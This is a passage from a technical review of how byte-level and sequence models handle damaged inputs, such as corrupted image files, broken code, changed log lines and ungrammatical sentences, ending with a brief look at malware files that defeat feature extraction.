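ByteFormer's accuracy depends heavily on the file format. On ImageNet, it scored 77.33% on TIFF files, which here stored uncompressed pixel values, and 65.92% on JPEGs. A transformer of similar size that read decoded pixels scored 72.20%. A byte of 255 in one of these TIFFs always means a bright value, but a JPEG byte has no fixed meaning because Huffman codes run across byte boundaries. Accuracy also depends on the local order of the bytes. Randomly shuffling them in both training and testing reduced accuracy on JPEGs from 61% to 3%, while reversing the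 whole file made no difference.

Horton and colleagues trained a separate network for every format. In *Image Bitstream Fine-grained Understanding for Privacy-Friendly AIoT*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a single ByteFormer-based model on several formats. It identified the correct breed, out of 120, for 57.63% of dog photographs stored as JPEGs. On intact WebP and PNG files its accuracy was 0.44%, below the 0.83% expected from guessing. A byte-level model can therefore be far more accurate on a damaged JPEG than on an intact PNG, although a decoder would remove almost all of the shift between formats by turning the files into pixels.

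### The corruption simulator

In *Bitstream Action Recognition is Byte Modeling*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that damages files by controlled amounts. It cuts a file into segments of *S* bytes and selects each segment with probability *P*. It applies bit flips to a selected segment with probability *p*<sub>f</sub> and byte loss otherwise, damaging each byte in the segment with probability *q*. A flip inverts one of the byte's eight bits, while a loss deletes the byte and moves every later byte one position earlier. The expected share of damaged bytes is *P* × *q*.

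| Level | *S* | *P* and *q* | Bytes damaged | Stanford40 files that still decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 128 | 0.35 | 12.25% | 0.45–1.07% |
| Medium | 64 | 0.55 | 30.25% | 0.04–0.05% |
| Heavy | 32 | 0.65 | 42.25% | 0% |
| Extreme | 16 | 0.75 | 56.25% | 0% |

Even the "light" level damages about 5,400 bytes in a typical file of 44,000. It selects about 120 of the file's 344 segments and damages about 45 bytes in each. Each level has three versions (flips only, losses only, and an even mixture), so there are twelve damaged test sets and one intact set.

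The photographs come from Stanford40, which has 40 classes of everyday actions, and PPMI, which has 24 classes of people with musical instruments. A later study added the ten action classes of VOC2012. The researchers cropped every image to 224 by 224 pixels and saved it as a JPEG at quality 100. They checked that file length was almost no help in predicting the class, since a byte-level model could have exploited it.

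### What happened to each model

*ByteAction* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares a new model with thirteen earlier ones. Five classify decoded pixels, three need only partial decoding, and five read raw bytes. The table gives accuracy on Stanford40 for the pixel model that scored best on intact files, for ByteFormer, and for three models whose training also included damaged files. The middle row and BRACE come from the study that introduced the simulator.

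| Model | Training | Intact | Light | Medium | Heavy | Extreme | Average under damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, after decoding | Clean-only | 87.55 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ByteFormer | Clean-only | 61.33 | 53.38 | 25.64 | 12.50 | 5.91 | 24.36 |
| ByteFormer with damaged examples | Corruption | 60.59 | – | – | – | – | 29.86 |
| BRACE | Corruption | 62.95 | 59.15 | 45.70 | 32.01 | 18.15 | 38.75 |
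| ByteAction | Corruption | 62.00 | 59.32 | 50.62 | 41.70 | 26.75 | 44.60 |

Only the ByteFormer row tests whether a byte-level model trained on well-formed files can classify damaged ones. The ByteAction paper states that ByteFormer was not trained on corrupted files. Its descriptions of the eight decoding models and the four other byte-level models mention no damaged training files either. BRACE and ByteAction were both trained on files damaged by the same simulator that produced the test sets.

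The decoding pipelines were less accurate than chance, although both papers report that they fell to chance. A file that failed to decode counted as an error, so their accuracy was close to zero, while guessing would have given 2.5%. The pipelines fell to chance only on the papers' other measure, mean average precision, which has a floor of 2.5% when every file gets the same confidence. In the formula for overall accuracy, the pipelines have *r* above 0.99 and the scoring rule sets *b* to zero, so these results mostly measure the decoder.

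At the Light level, an average of 0.69% of Stanford40 files still decoded. ConvNeXt classified 0.02% of all files correctly, which is only about 3% of the decodable ones. The Transform-Bitstream Classifier, which needs only partial decoding, classified 0.20% correctly, or about 29% of the decodable files, the same as its accuracy on intact ones. Either the decoded pixels were much more misleading than the partly decoded data, or the researchers did not score the two classifiers in quite the same way.

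That classifier builds on early work by Hill and Bull (2021), in *Transform and Bitstream Domain Image Classification*. They reached about 60% accuracy on a set of 101 object classes by feeding a network the undecoded bits of each block, and they expected bit errors to affect it less. But their program used the end-of-block codes to split the file into blocks, so it still needed a parser.

The most important result in the table is ByteFormer's at the Light level, where it kept 87% of its intact accuracy on files that almost no standard decoder could open. A likely reason is its reliance on local patterns, described in the theory section. The simulator leaves 65% of the 128-byte segments untouched at this level. ByteFormer's first layers process short runs of bytes and its last step averages over the file, so it can use any stretch that still resembles its training data. A standard decoder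 usually fails on these files because it needs the whole chain of codes to be intact.

This tolerance falls quickly as damage increases. ByteFormer lost 8 points over the first 12% of damage and another 28 over the next 18%, and was within a few points of chance at the Extreme level. ByteAction declined more slowly at first, losing under 3 points at the Light level, about 9 at each of the next two, and 15 between Heavy and Extreme. Both declines are gradual compared with the decoder's abrupt failure. But the lightest damage tested was 12%, so these tests skip the whole range in which the decoder goes from opening every file to opening almost none.

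The pattern held on the other datasets. On PPMI, ByteFormer fell from 50.07% to 4.99%, close to the 4.17% expected by chance. ByteAction raised the average under damage from 16.42% to 31.27% on PPMI and from 28.68% to 47.20% on VOC2012.

Reading bytes is not enough to classify damaged files well. The four other byte-level models performed poorly even on intact files. MambaByte scored 3.38% on Stanford40 at every level of damage because it had learned almost nothing.

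### What corruption training added

BRACE uses two copies of ByteFormer during training. One stays fixed and receives the intact file, while the other usually receives a damaged version and learns to match the first copy's internal representation and prediction. ByteAction uses no fixed copy. Its model receives a mildly damaged and a more severely damaged version of each file, and training penalises any difference between the two predictions. ByteAction also arranges the bytes in a grid and overwrites whole regions with zeros or random values.

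These methods help more than just adding damaged files to the training data. The BRACE paper found that ordinary training with damaged files raised ByteFormer's average accuracy from 24.36% to 29.86%. Matching the fixed copy added almost 9 more points, and ByteAction's average was higher still. Accuracy on intact files hardly changed.

ByteAction also handled heavier damage than it was trained on, though the damage was of the same kind. In training, the simulator damaged at most 25% of bytes before overwriting regions, while the three harsher test levels start at 30%.

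At the Medium level, ByteFormer misclassified 74% of files and ByteAction 49%. Lost information can therefore explain at most about 49 points of ByteFormer's error, and at least 25 points came from its training. At the Light level, the gap between the models is only 6 points, so with clean-only training ByteFormer had already recovered most of what anyone has yet shown to be recoverable.

ByteAction works better as a fallback for a decoder than as a replacement. On intact files, it scores 25 points lower than ConvNeXt. If all the damaged files in a collection were at the Light level, they would have to make up about 30% of the collection before ByteAction alone beat ConvNeXt alone. As a fallback, ByteAction helps whatever share of the files is damaged. With 4% damaged, ConvNeXt alone would score about 84.1%. Passing the undecodable files to ByteAction would raise this to 86.4%, and passing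 them to the clean-only ByteFormer would raise it to 86.2%.

### Milder damage to photographs of dogs

Yu and colleagues tested lighter damage and compared clean-only training with corruption training more directly. Their model passes the output of a ByteFormer encoder to a small text generator, which writes a description that begins with the breed of the dog pictured. They replaced 2%, 5% or 10% of a file's bytes with random values, deleted the same shares, or repeated 10% or 20% of the bytes two to four times each. They always left the first four bytes intact. The table gives the percentage of breeds named correctly, averaged over these amounts.

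| | Intact | Replaced | Deleted | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their model, clean-only training | 62.94 | 55.02 | 57.44 | 20.18 |
| Their model, corruption training | 57.63 | 51.24 | 52.50 | 20.59 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, after decoding | 81.71 | 1.30 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Files that still decode | 100 | 34.47 | 8.77 | 13.20 |

The clean-only version did better on replaced and deleted bytes, and the two versions did about equally well on repeated bytes. Corruption training did reduce the relative drop on most measures, as Yu and colleagues emphasise, but partly because that version started from a lower score. The encoder's weights stayed fixed, so corruption training could change only the parts that turn its output into words. In ByteAction, the whole network learned from damaged files, which probably explains why it gained so much more.

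Repeating bytes hurt the model much more than the other kinds of damage, including deletion, which it tolerated. Part of the reason may be that repeating a fifth of the bytes several times makes a file much longer, and the model reads only the first 16,384 bytes. The researchers blame the change in length and structure, which disrupts how ByteFormer shortens and divides the sequence.

The model's descriptions are a poor guide to how much it has understood. Its score on CIDEr, which is based on the words a description shares with a reference, fell only from 0.634 on intact JPEGs to 0.624 on files with replaced bytes, while breed accuracy fell by 6 points. On WebP files, where the model could not recognise breeds at all, it still scored 0.408 because it went on writing fluent descriptions of dogs. A user could not spot these errors without seeing the picture.

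Some of the pipeline results are also hard to believe. The paper reports that two commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1, never correctly named a breed when the image file was damaged. Yet in one of the paper's examples, with 2% of bytes replaced, Gemini correctly described a husky lying on a carpet and attributed the neon blocks across its face to digital artefacts.

### Did the pipelines get a fair chance?

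The husky example suggests that a pipeline can achieve accuracy above zero if something recovers the picture from the file. The action-recognition studies used standard decoders, and even those differ in strictness. Pérez and colleagues found that OpenCV still produced pictures from files it had flagged as corrupt.

The header is the easiest part to fix. A typical header in these files is about 600 bytes, or five segments at the Light level, and all five are undamaged only about 12% of the time. But every test image went through the same encoder with the same size and quality settings, so the headers should be nearly identical. ByteFormer had in effect learned those settings in training. A repair program could have given the decoder the same settings by copying the header from any intact file.

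Restart markers would have helped less. An image of this size has 14 rows of 16-pixel squares. With a marker after each row, five wrong bytes in the image data would usually spoil at most five rows. At the Light level, though, each row spans about 25 segments, and the chance that the simulator leaves all of them unchanged is about one in 50,000.

An error-tolerant decoder by Liu, Wang and colleagues can continue without markers. When it hits an error, it discards the current group of blocks, moves forward one bit and tries again until a group decodes. A second program detects abrupt changes between neighbouring blocks and corrects the colours and positions. Neural networks then restore detail using the thumbnail that many cameras store in the header. At best, the result was off by about 3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. However, the thumbnail is a second copy of the picture, and many files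 don't have one.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Bitstream-corrupted Harsh Visual Understanding*, tested pipelines more fairly, using video. They damaged between 0.75% and 5.25% of bytes and used a permissive decoder that keeps whatever frames or regions it can recover. On H.264 video from one dataset, five programs that locate people's joints placed between 26% and 69% of the joints correctly. Adding a byte-level model's guess at the action raised the range to between 48% and 83%. The recovered frames were therefore useful on their own, but the bytes evidently held additional information, since both versions had the same damaged inputs and training procedure.

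Repair becomes much harder as damage spreads. In *BiNar*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared eight restoration methods on images with damage in the first quarter, half, three quarters or all of the file. The best method reduced the typical pixel error only from about 60 to 44. BiNar, which reached about 41, reads the damaged bytes, writes a description of the scene and passes it to an image generator. Its restored images were much closer to the originals in general content, but the generator has to invent details that the description lacks. Such an image may help a classifier but could badly mislead a person looking for evidence in it.

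The same study shows that decoded pixels and raw bytes complement each other. Descriptions drawn from the decoded image scored 0.35 on a measure of shared words, those from the bytes 0.48, and those from both 0.50. When the descriptions were used to guide repair, those from the bytes worked slightly better than those from the decoded image with damage in a quarter of the file, and their advantage was roughly ten times larger with damage throughout.

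There is some evidence that a learned model trained only on intact files can also repair damaged bytes before decoding. Pérez and colleagues trained a language model to predict the next byte of small JPEGs. When they changed one byte in a file, the byte the model rated least likely was the changed one in 84% of digit files and 80% of photographs. Given the location of the changed byte, the model restored the original value 76% and 78% of the time. It restored every file that OpenCV had rejected, probably because most of those had damage in the header, which varies little from file to file. These tests involved one error at a time, with every earlier byte correct, so they are weak evidence about a file with 5,400 errors.

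A fair baseline for ByteAction would combine a standard header, an error-tolerant decoder, and an image classifier trained on that decoder's output. At a few per cent damage, this pipeline might well outperform ByteAction, given ConvNeXt's large lead on intact images. At 30% or more, the decoder would probably recover too little for any classifier to use.

### Simulated and real damage

Researchers who damage image files themselves can test the same labelled photographs intact and at every level of damage. Any fall in accuracy must then come from the damage, whereas in the tests on new hospitals and cameras it could also have come from a harder set of pictures. A high score also proves that information about the class survived the damage.

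The simulator's developers call it realistic because errors can strike any byte of a real file, but they do not compare its output with recorded damage. Real faults often have a structure that the simulator lacks. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe worn flash memory in encrypted phones, where one wrong bit corrupts two neighbouring 16-byte blocks after decryption, but the damage stays within a sector of 512 or 4,096 bytes. An interrupted upload, like those from Fergus's camera traps, removes the end of the file and leaves the rest intact. A decoder can often show the top of such a picture, so the byte-level model's advantage over the pipeline could be much smaller than in these tests, or the pipeline could do better. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their method on natural transmission errors.

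The 2026 results also need independent replication. All five studies share an author, Kejun Wu of Huazhong University of Science and Technology. The BRACE and ByteAction papers report identical scores for their shared baselines on Stanford40 and PPMI, so those scores are a single set of measurements.

Random damage is also unrelated to the label, since the simulator damages files the same way whatever the image shows. In malformed PDFs, by contrast, the damage was itself a sign of malice, and byte-level malware detectors face attackers who choose which bytes to change.

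## Broken code, changed logs and ungrammatical text

A wrong character in a program or a sentence usually leaves the rest readable, whereas a wrong byte in a JPEG can scramble everything after it. Models that read code or text as a plain sequence can therefore recover much of what strict parsers reject. Some of the evidence comes from real people's errors, which the image experiments lacked. But on well-formed sentences with unfamiliar structure, parsers designed around trees have beaten plain sequence models by a wide margin.

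### One missing bracket

This Python program adds up three prices and prints the total:

```
prices = [3, 5, 4]
total = 0
for price in prices:
    total = total + price
print("Total:", total
```

The last line lacks its closing bracket. Many tools that analyse code start by building a syntax tree, in which the loop is a node and the addition inside it is a branch of that node. A strict parser accepts the first four lines, reaches the end of the file with a bracket still open, and returns an error instead of a tree. A model that takes syntax trees as input therefore has no input for this file.

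A token-sequence model reads the same program as a list of tokens, which here are words, numbers and symbols. Not counting line breaks and indentation, the correct program has 28 tokens, and the broken one has all but the last.

Those tokens are useful only if the model can still interpret text that contains something unexpected. Bau and Andreas (2021), in *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, cut sentences short, added a common word that did not fit, and recorded what small language models predicted next. They compared the predictions with two simple rules. The local rule uses only the last word, and the global rule ignores the last word and uses everything before it. The models followed a mixture of the two, which this formula described best:

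*p*(next word) ∝ *p*<sub>global</sub><sup>λ₁</sup> × *p*<sub>local</sub><sup>λ₂</sup>,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights between 0 and 1. Suppose both weights are 1. A word with probability 0.3 under each rule gets a score of 0.09, while a word with 0.6 under one rule and 0.01 under the other gets 0.006. The models therefore favoured words that suited both the odd word and the rest of the sentence, so one bad token did not make them discard the context. In artificial languages, replacing random words during training made the models rely slightly more on the rest of the sentence.

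### A parser trained on broken code

Ahmed, Devanbu and Hellendoorn, in *Learning Lenient Parsing & Typing via Indirect Supervision*, trained a Java parser that returns a syntax tree even when the code is incomplete or wrong. They wanted it to read beginners' exercises and short code examples from Stack Overflow. They checked 200 of the Stack Overflow examples by hand and estimated that coding errors made 28% of them impossible to parse, even inside a dummy program that supplied the missing surrounding code.

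Training such a parser takes many pairs of broken code and correct trees. The researchers made these pairs from 50 popular projects on GitHub, where most code is well-formed. They used an ordinary parser to produce the trees, cut the files into about two million fragments, and damaged roughly half of them. The tree of the undamaged version served as the right answer. If they deleted the semicolon after `int x = 0`, for example, the target tree contained a node marking the missing semicolon.

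The researchers modelled the damage on real mistakes. In a sample of 200 student programs, 36.5% of the errors involved semicolons and 19.5% involved curly braces, which mark where a block of code begins and ends. Students also tend to type a symbol twice, as in `x = 0;}}`, so 70% of the symbols the researchers inserted repeated a neighbouring symbol.

Matching braces can be hundreds of tokens apart, so a second network handles only braces. The researchers reduced 1.5 million files to little more than keywords and braces, then added or removed braces for the network to correct. When the lenient parser receives code with unbalanced braces, this network repairs them first. The parser then splits the code into statements, uses the first network to parse each one, and assembles the results into a full tree.

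The first network produced exactly the right tree for 94.5% of artificially damaged fragments that it had not seen, only slightly below its 95.7% on intact ones. But the ordinary parser gets every intact fragment right by definition, because its trees were used as the correct answers.

Of the 200 examples in the Stack Overflow test, 178 were Java. The table shows how many each parser turned into a usable tree.

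| Fragments | Ordinary parser | Lenient parser | Ordinary parser, then lenient parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 that the ordinary parser accepts | 123 | 90 | 123 |
| 55 that it rejects | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| All 178 | 123 (69.1%) | 126 (70.8%) | 159 (89.3%) |

The lenient parser gained 36 fragments as a fallback, whereas it would have gained three as a replacement for the ordinary parser. The fallback result also gives a direct measurement of *b*, the accuracy on rejected inputs, on real errors. It is 65%, though with only 55 fragments the true figure could be from about 53% to 78%. Two of the authors graded these trees by hand because no parser could supply the answers.

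The student programs came from Blackbox, a collection that records beginners' code as they write it. Unlike Py150, which contains only files that parse, Blackbox keeps each broken version along with the student's correction. On 200,000 programs with a single wrong token, the lenient parser's first suggestion matched the student's correction exactly 56.4% of the time. The figure fell to 19% with two errors and 9% with three. If the parser had an independent 56.4% chance of fixing each error, it would have fixed 32% of the programs with two errors and 18% of those with three. Evidently, either errors in the same program make each other harder to fix, or programs with several errors are harder in other ways.

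Matching the student's correction is a strict test, because a broken program can often be made valid in several ways. One student left out a closing brace at the end of two nested loops, near a command that draws the picture. The program is valid with the brace on either side of the command, but it draws the picture once if the brace comes before the command and on every pass of the outer loop if it comes after. Two code editors, Eclipse and IntelliJ, suggested a different position from the student's. The brace network had learned that nested loops usually close together, and it chose the student's position. Another student might have wanted the opposite, and a parser cannot determine which was intended from the code alone.

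The lenient parser's accuracy fell from about 63% on programs of fewer than 300 tokens to about 20% on those near 3,000. The brace network was essential. In a sample of 4,925 programs with unbalanced braces, the full system fixed 3,253, but it fixed only 36 without that network. The network was also the system's weak point, since it succeeded on 88% of such programs under 100 tokens but only about 7% of those between 900 and 1,000.

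For comparison, the researchers retrained an earlier repair model, DeepFix, on 200,000 real student errors. DeepFix did better than the lenient parser on programs of up to 100 tokens (76% against 65%), but far worse on long ones. The researchers also report 77% for a combination of the lenient parser and two versions of DeepFix, and propose that a compiler could choose among the three suggested fixes. The 77% is an upper limit for this approach, because it counts a program as fixed if any of the three was right. A compiler can only reject code that breaks the rules of the language, so it cannot identify which of two valid fixes the student meant.

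Short code examples often omit the lines that declare what type of value each name stands for, so Ahmed and colleagues also used a third network to guess the types from the surrounding code. It labelled every name correctly in at least half of the examples with very common types. In the median example with Android's own types, which were rarer in its training data, it labelled about 50% of names correctly.

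### Language models and compilers

General-purpose language models can repair code without special training for the task. In *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, Zhang, Pientka and Si (2026) tested nine of them on student programs in OCaml, a less common programming language. They used 50 programs with syntax errors, 50 with type errors (the program parses but, for example, adds a number to a piece of text) and 50 with logical errors (the program runs but gives wrong results). Each model tried to repair each program five times. The table gives the percentage of perfect repairs for four of the models.

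| Model | Syntax errors | Type errors | Logical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 82.4 | 80.2 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 81.2 | 75.6 | 67.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.4 | 72.0 | 68.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.4 | 40.8 | 37.6 |

The models score highest on the programs in the first column, which a parser rejects, and lower on those in the last two, which it accepts. For a language model, a syntax error seems to be just another mistake in the text, and a fairly easy one. The comparison isn't perfect, because the programs differ between columns and the models received the compiler's error message only for syntax and type errors. All four models are generations old, so the percentages understate what current models can do.

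Failures in large software projects are harder to repair. *ComBench* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) collected 200 cases in which the code of OpenSSL, Bitcoin or two other large projects would not compile. Only 23 were syntax errors, so most of this code would have passed a parser and failed at a later check. The largest group, 85 cases, concerned declarations. GPT-5 received the relevant files and the compiler's messages, and had one attempt at each case. After its changes, the code compiled in 146 cases (73%). The researchers examined the changes by hand and found that they did what the developers had intended in only 82 cases (41%).

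Of the 146 repairs that compiled, 64 (44%) were silent errors. In one case, the compiler could not find a component called `span`. The model loaded the standard version that comes with newer editions of C++, but Bitcoin's developers had written their own version and designed the project around it.

An agent can search the project, run the compiler and try again. Li and colleagues compared single attempts with an agent that started with only the error log. With Claude Sonnet 4, the number of cases that compiled rose from 114 to 131, and the number of correct repairs from 68 to 84. The smaller model Qwen3-32B did slightly worse as an agent, with 38 correct repairs instead of 42. Access to a compiler helped Claude fix more programs, but it didn't reduce the number of wrong repairs that compiled, which was 46 in single attempts and 47 with the agent. This is to be expected, because a compiler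 doesn't check whether a program does what the programmer intended.

The benefit is larger when the errors are the model's own. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026), the number of faulty solutions fell from 948 to 334 and syntax errors fell by 75.5% when models could use a compiler while writing programs.

A repaired data file is harder to check than repaired code because it can't be compiled or run. If a table saved as text has lost a comma, a model may insert one that makes the file parse but puts numbers in the wrong columns. Unless the file contains a checksum or a total, the only way to check the repair is usually to compare it with another copy of the data.

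A language model could also replace the parser and write the syntax tree itself. Ma, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Exploring Code Analysis*, and in the latest version of the study the best of 21 models score above 90%. They recommend checking the trees because a model's output can vary between runs. A conventional parser is faster, cheaper and consistent on well-formed code, so the model is worth using mainly where that parser fails. However, the study provides little evidence about code that conventional parsers can't handle, because its reference trees come from those parsers.

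Reading tokens directly also has a disadvantage when code parses. Rabbi (2026), in *HEJ-Robust*, rewrote faulty Java programs in eight ways that did not change their behaviour, and gave the results to five models trained to repair code. Performance dropped by over 50% under several of the rewrites. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports a similar weakness when models predict a program's output. Most models did slightly worse after changes to the program or its input, and GPT-5.2 did substantially worse. A token-sequence model has to learn to ignore some superficial differences, such as spacing and redundant brackets, that a syntax tree would remove from its input.

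Gaps in the training data can do more harm. In *SimSCOOD*, Hajipour, Yu and colleagues (2022) removed every example of a particular language element, such as `else`, from the data for the final training stage of six older code models. The examples made up only about 3% of that data, and the models had probably seen these elements earlier in training. Even so, the researchers describe the failures on the missing elements as "catastrophic".

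### Log lines that change

Log files have the same problem in a milder form. Most software writes a line of text for each event, and other programs search those lines for particular values. *FlexParser* (Rücker and Maier, 2022) gives the example of a health app that writes "Number of steps" before each count, until an update changes the wording to "Number of strides". The log has no formal grammar, so the new line breaks no rule, but a parser that looks for the old wording no longer finds the value. Such changes are common. An earlier study cited in the paper reports that 36% of log messages at Google change at least once.

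The study compared five neural networks with eleven parsers that look for recurring patterns, using logs from seven systems with one value to extract from each. The researchers trained the networks on 6,000 labelled lines per log. In 2,000 further lines, they replaced the word that identifies the value with a synonym or a misspelling, starting at line 500, 1,000 or 1,500. They scored each parser by F1, which combines the share of extracted values that are correct with the share of values found, and has a maximum of 1.

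Drain, the best of the pattern-based parsers, had a perfect score on six of the seven unchanged logs. When the wording changed at line 500, it still had a perfect score on two logs but scored 0.55 or less on the other five. FlexParser, the best neural network, scored at least 0.94 on every unchanged log. The new wording changed its score on only one log, from 0.942 to 0.917. FlexParser reads the whole line, so it can recognise a familiar message from the words that stayed the same.

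The exception involved the health app, which writes two nearly identical lines, one with `totalCalories` and one with `totalAltitude`. When the word `totalCalories` changed, little else distinguished the lines, and the network sometimes missed the calorie count.

The experiment made Drain's collapse look worse than it was. The researchers let Drain learn again from the changed logs, but then extracted values with a single template, which could fit the old wording or the new one but not both. An operator who kept both templates would probably have lost much less. FlexParser also had an advantage that it would lack in practice. It chose its answer from a fixed vocabulary of 10,000 words and numbers, and the researchers made sure that the vocabulary included the values to be extracted. Real logs keep producing new numbers, and FlexParser could not have returned a number outside its vocabulary.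 The experiment also changed only one word per line.

A current language model doesn't have this limit, because it can copy a number directly from the log line, and it can follow a written instruction without thousands of labelled examples. The obstacle is volume, since Rücker and Maier mention cloud systems that write up to 200 million lines an hour, or about 55,000 a second. The practical approach is again to use the model as a fallback, so that fast templates process the lines they match and the model handles the rest, perhaps by writing a new template.

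### Sentence parsers on ungrammatical text

Parsers for human language usually accept any input. They learn from sentences with hand-made parse trees, score the possible trees for a new sentence and return the best one they find, even if the sentence is nonsense. A linguistic pipeline can therefore continue after almost any input, but parsing errors produce no warning.

Hashemi and Hwa (2016), in *An Evaluation of Parser Robustness for Ungrammatical Sentences*, measured how much grammatical errors disturb parsers. They parsed each faulty sentence and its corrected version, then counted how many links between words the two trees shared, leaving out links to words that appeared in only one version. For example, "I appreciate all about this" should give nearly the same tree as "I appreciate all this". They tested seven parsers trained only on edited newspaper text, so the training data was almost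 entirely clean.

On sentences by learners of English, all seven parsers scored about 93 out of 100. On machine translations from systems of the time, they scored between 73 and 78. Half of the learners' sentences had only one error, while more than a quarter of the machine translations needed at least ten changes, so the number of errors probably explains much of the gap. The spacing of the errors also mattered. On machine translations with three errors, the Yara parser scored 91.5 when the errors were far apart and 79.1 when they were close together.

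Parsers trained only on clean text thus degrade gracefully on naturally occurring errors. However, the scores measure only consistency, so a parser that misread both versions of a sentence in the same way would lose no points.

Training on tweets, which are closer to the informal and faulty text in the tests, raised one parser's score on learners' English from 93.1 to 94.4 but lowered the scores of two neural parsers to about 89. The collection had only 717 tweets for training, too few for the neural parsers.

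### When built-in structure helps

Neural networks were not clearly better than older statistical methods at handling new kinds of text. Fried, Kitaev and Klein (2019), in *Cross-Domain Generalization of Neural Constituency Parsers*, trained both kinds of parser on *Wall Street Journal* articles and tested them on other text. A neural parser scored 91.47 on the newspaper and an older one scored 91.48. On text from the web, they scored 79.07 and 79.91. Adding BERT, which was trained on books and Wikipedia, roughly halved the neural parser's errors on the web text, raising its score to 89.27. But it also halved the errors on the newspaper, so it did not make the parser any less sensitive to the change of domain.

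They also compared two parsers that use BERT. The first labels each stretch of words separately, and the second builds the tree step by step, taking into account what it has already built. On web text, their overall scores were close (88.72 and 89.27), but the first got the whole tree right for 41.83% of sentences and the second for 43.98%. The second parser's advantage grew with phrase length, which had little effect on the overall score because most phrases are short.

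COGS, a test made of artificial English sentences, shows a much larger effect. Its 21 types of test case combine familiar words and structures in ways that do not occur in training. In 16 types, a familiar word appears in a new role, and the methods of the time solved these almost perfectly. Three types require a new sentence structure. For example, training sentences contain phrases nested up to two deep, such as "a ball in a bowl on the table", while test sentences nest them 3 to 12 deep.

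*Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues, 2022) compared the Berkeley parser, which builds a tree from scored phrases, with BART, a language model that writes the tree as a string of symbols. The table gives the percentage of trees that were entirely correct.

| New structure | Berkeley parser | BART |
|---|---|---|
| A phrase that modified only objects now modifies the subject ("The cake on the table burned") | 84 | 1 |
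| Deeper nesting of clauses ("Emma said that Noah knew that …") | 95 | 4 |
| Deeper nesting of phrases ("… in a bowl on the table on the floor") | 98 | 8 |
| All 21 types | 99 | 83 |

The gap comes from how the two systems produce the tree, not from a difference between learned models and hand-written rules, since both are neural networks. The Berkeley parser can only return a tree, and it can apply the same step at any depth. BART apparently learned typical sequences instead. This failure is hard to see in BART's overall score of 83%, because most of the test types need no new structure.

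The results were much the same on the original task, translating sentences into logical formulas. Two parsers that build the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts reached overall accuracies above 98%. BART analysed "The baby on a tray in the house screamed" as if the baby had screamed the tray. Giving BART the correct syntax tree along with each sentence did not help it with new structures.

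Built-in structure works only if its assumptions suit the data. One of the two successful parsers at first got only 41% of the deeply nested phrases right, because it hadn't learned that each phrase in COGS always describes the noun just before it. Giving it the distances between words raised its score to 99%. Ordinary English doesn't follow this rule. In "She ate the cake with a fork", for example, "with a fork" describes the eating.

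These sequence models date from 2022 or earlier, and their scores are weak evidence about current language models. The test is also less meaningful for a model trained on much of the web, where sentences with four or five nested phrases are common, which is why COGS by tradition allows no training on other text. The warning about averages still applies. A model may do very well on inputs with one familiar kind of damage and fail on a combination that was not in its training data, as the lenient parser's results on programs with two or three errors also suggest. All the sentences in COGS are well-formed, so it does not show how either kind of parser would handle a broken one.

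### The tokeniser as a brittle first step

For most language models, a fixed program called a tokeniser first splits the text into units from a list and gives the model their numbers instead of the characters. Like a parser, the tokeniser is a first step in a pipeline, but it returns output for every input.

Older tokenisers used a list of whole words and replaced any word outside the list with a single placeholder. In one student program that Ahmed and colleagues discuss, the first word of a line is `imkport`, a misspelling of `import`. The lenient parser received only a placeholder for an unknown name, not the letters that nearly spell `import`, so it treated the line as two names side by side and put a full stop between them. DeepFix received the same placeholder but still repaired the line, because it also had the line number and had learned that Java programs tend to start with `import`.

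FlexParser also used a placeholder, but this did little harm because the network could identify the message from the words around the changed one. Replacing a word with a placeholder is a serious problem only when the word carries information that the context does not.

Current tokenisers usually work with pieces of words, so they can represent any spelling. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample of text. In the sample "low lower lowest", it joins *l* and *o* into *lo*, then *lo* and *w* into the single unit *low*. If someone types "lwo", neither join applies, and the model receives three letters that rarely occur in that order instead of one familiar unit. No information is lost, but the model can recover the word only if it learned during training how *low* is spelled,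 or if it has seen the same mistake before.

A byte-level language model receives "low" and "lwo" as three bytes each, with the first one unchanged. It has no list of units that could suit one language or type of text better than another. The two inputs are similar on the surface, but the model may still answer them differently. It has to learn that "lwo" probably means "low" while "now", which differs from "low" by a single byte, does not. Reading bytes also doesn't protect against scrambled input in general, since ByteFormer failed almost completely on shuffled JPEGs.

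Byte-level models also have to process longer sequences. If a typical unit covers four characters of English, the same page is about four times as long for a byte-level model. A standard transformer compares every position with every other, so it makes about sixteen times as many comparisons. Designers usually respond by grouping bytes inside the model, as ByteFormer does with its convolution. This grouping can adapt during training, whereas a tokeniser's list of units stays fixed once it is built.

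## Malicious files that defeat feature extraction

Malware scanners regularly receive files that their feature extractors cannot process, and some are built to cause this failure. Detectors that read raw bytes have existed for almost ten years, but no published study appears to have trained one only on Windows executables that parse and then tested it on executables that don't. Figures in the closest study, from 2024, imply that a byte-level detector missed at least half of the malicious files on which feature extraction had failed, though there were only a few dozen such files.

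### Files that run but yield no features

The Windows loader accepts some files that other parsers reject, so a program with a faulty header can still work as its author intended. *Pinky* (2023), a tool that records what malware does when it runs, has a custom loader to accept such files, which its developers found in circulation.

Packing is a much more common obstacle. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a short routine that restores it when the program runs. The packed file is usually well-formed, so the parser finishes without an error, but the features it extracts mostly describe the unpacking routine. *Delphi Scanner* (Brahimi, Cohadon and colleagues, 2026) classifies programs by the Windows functions they import. Its detector caught about 97% of 106 malicious programs when unpacked and about 92% of the same programs when packed. The loss is modest, but the test used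 only one packer, for which an unpacker is freely available.

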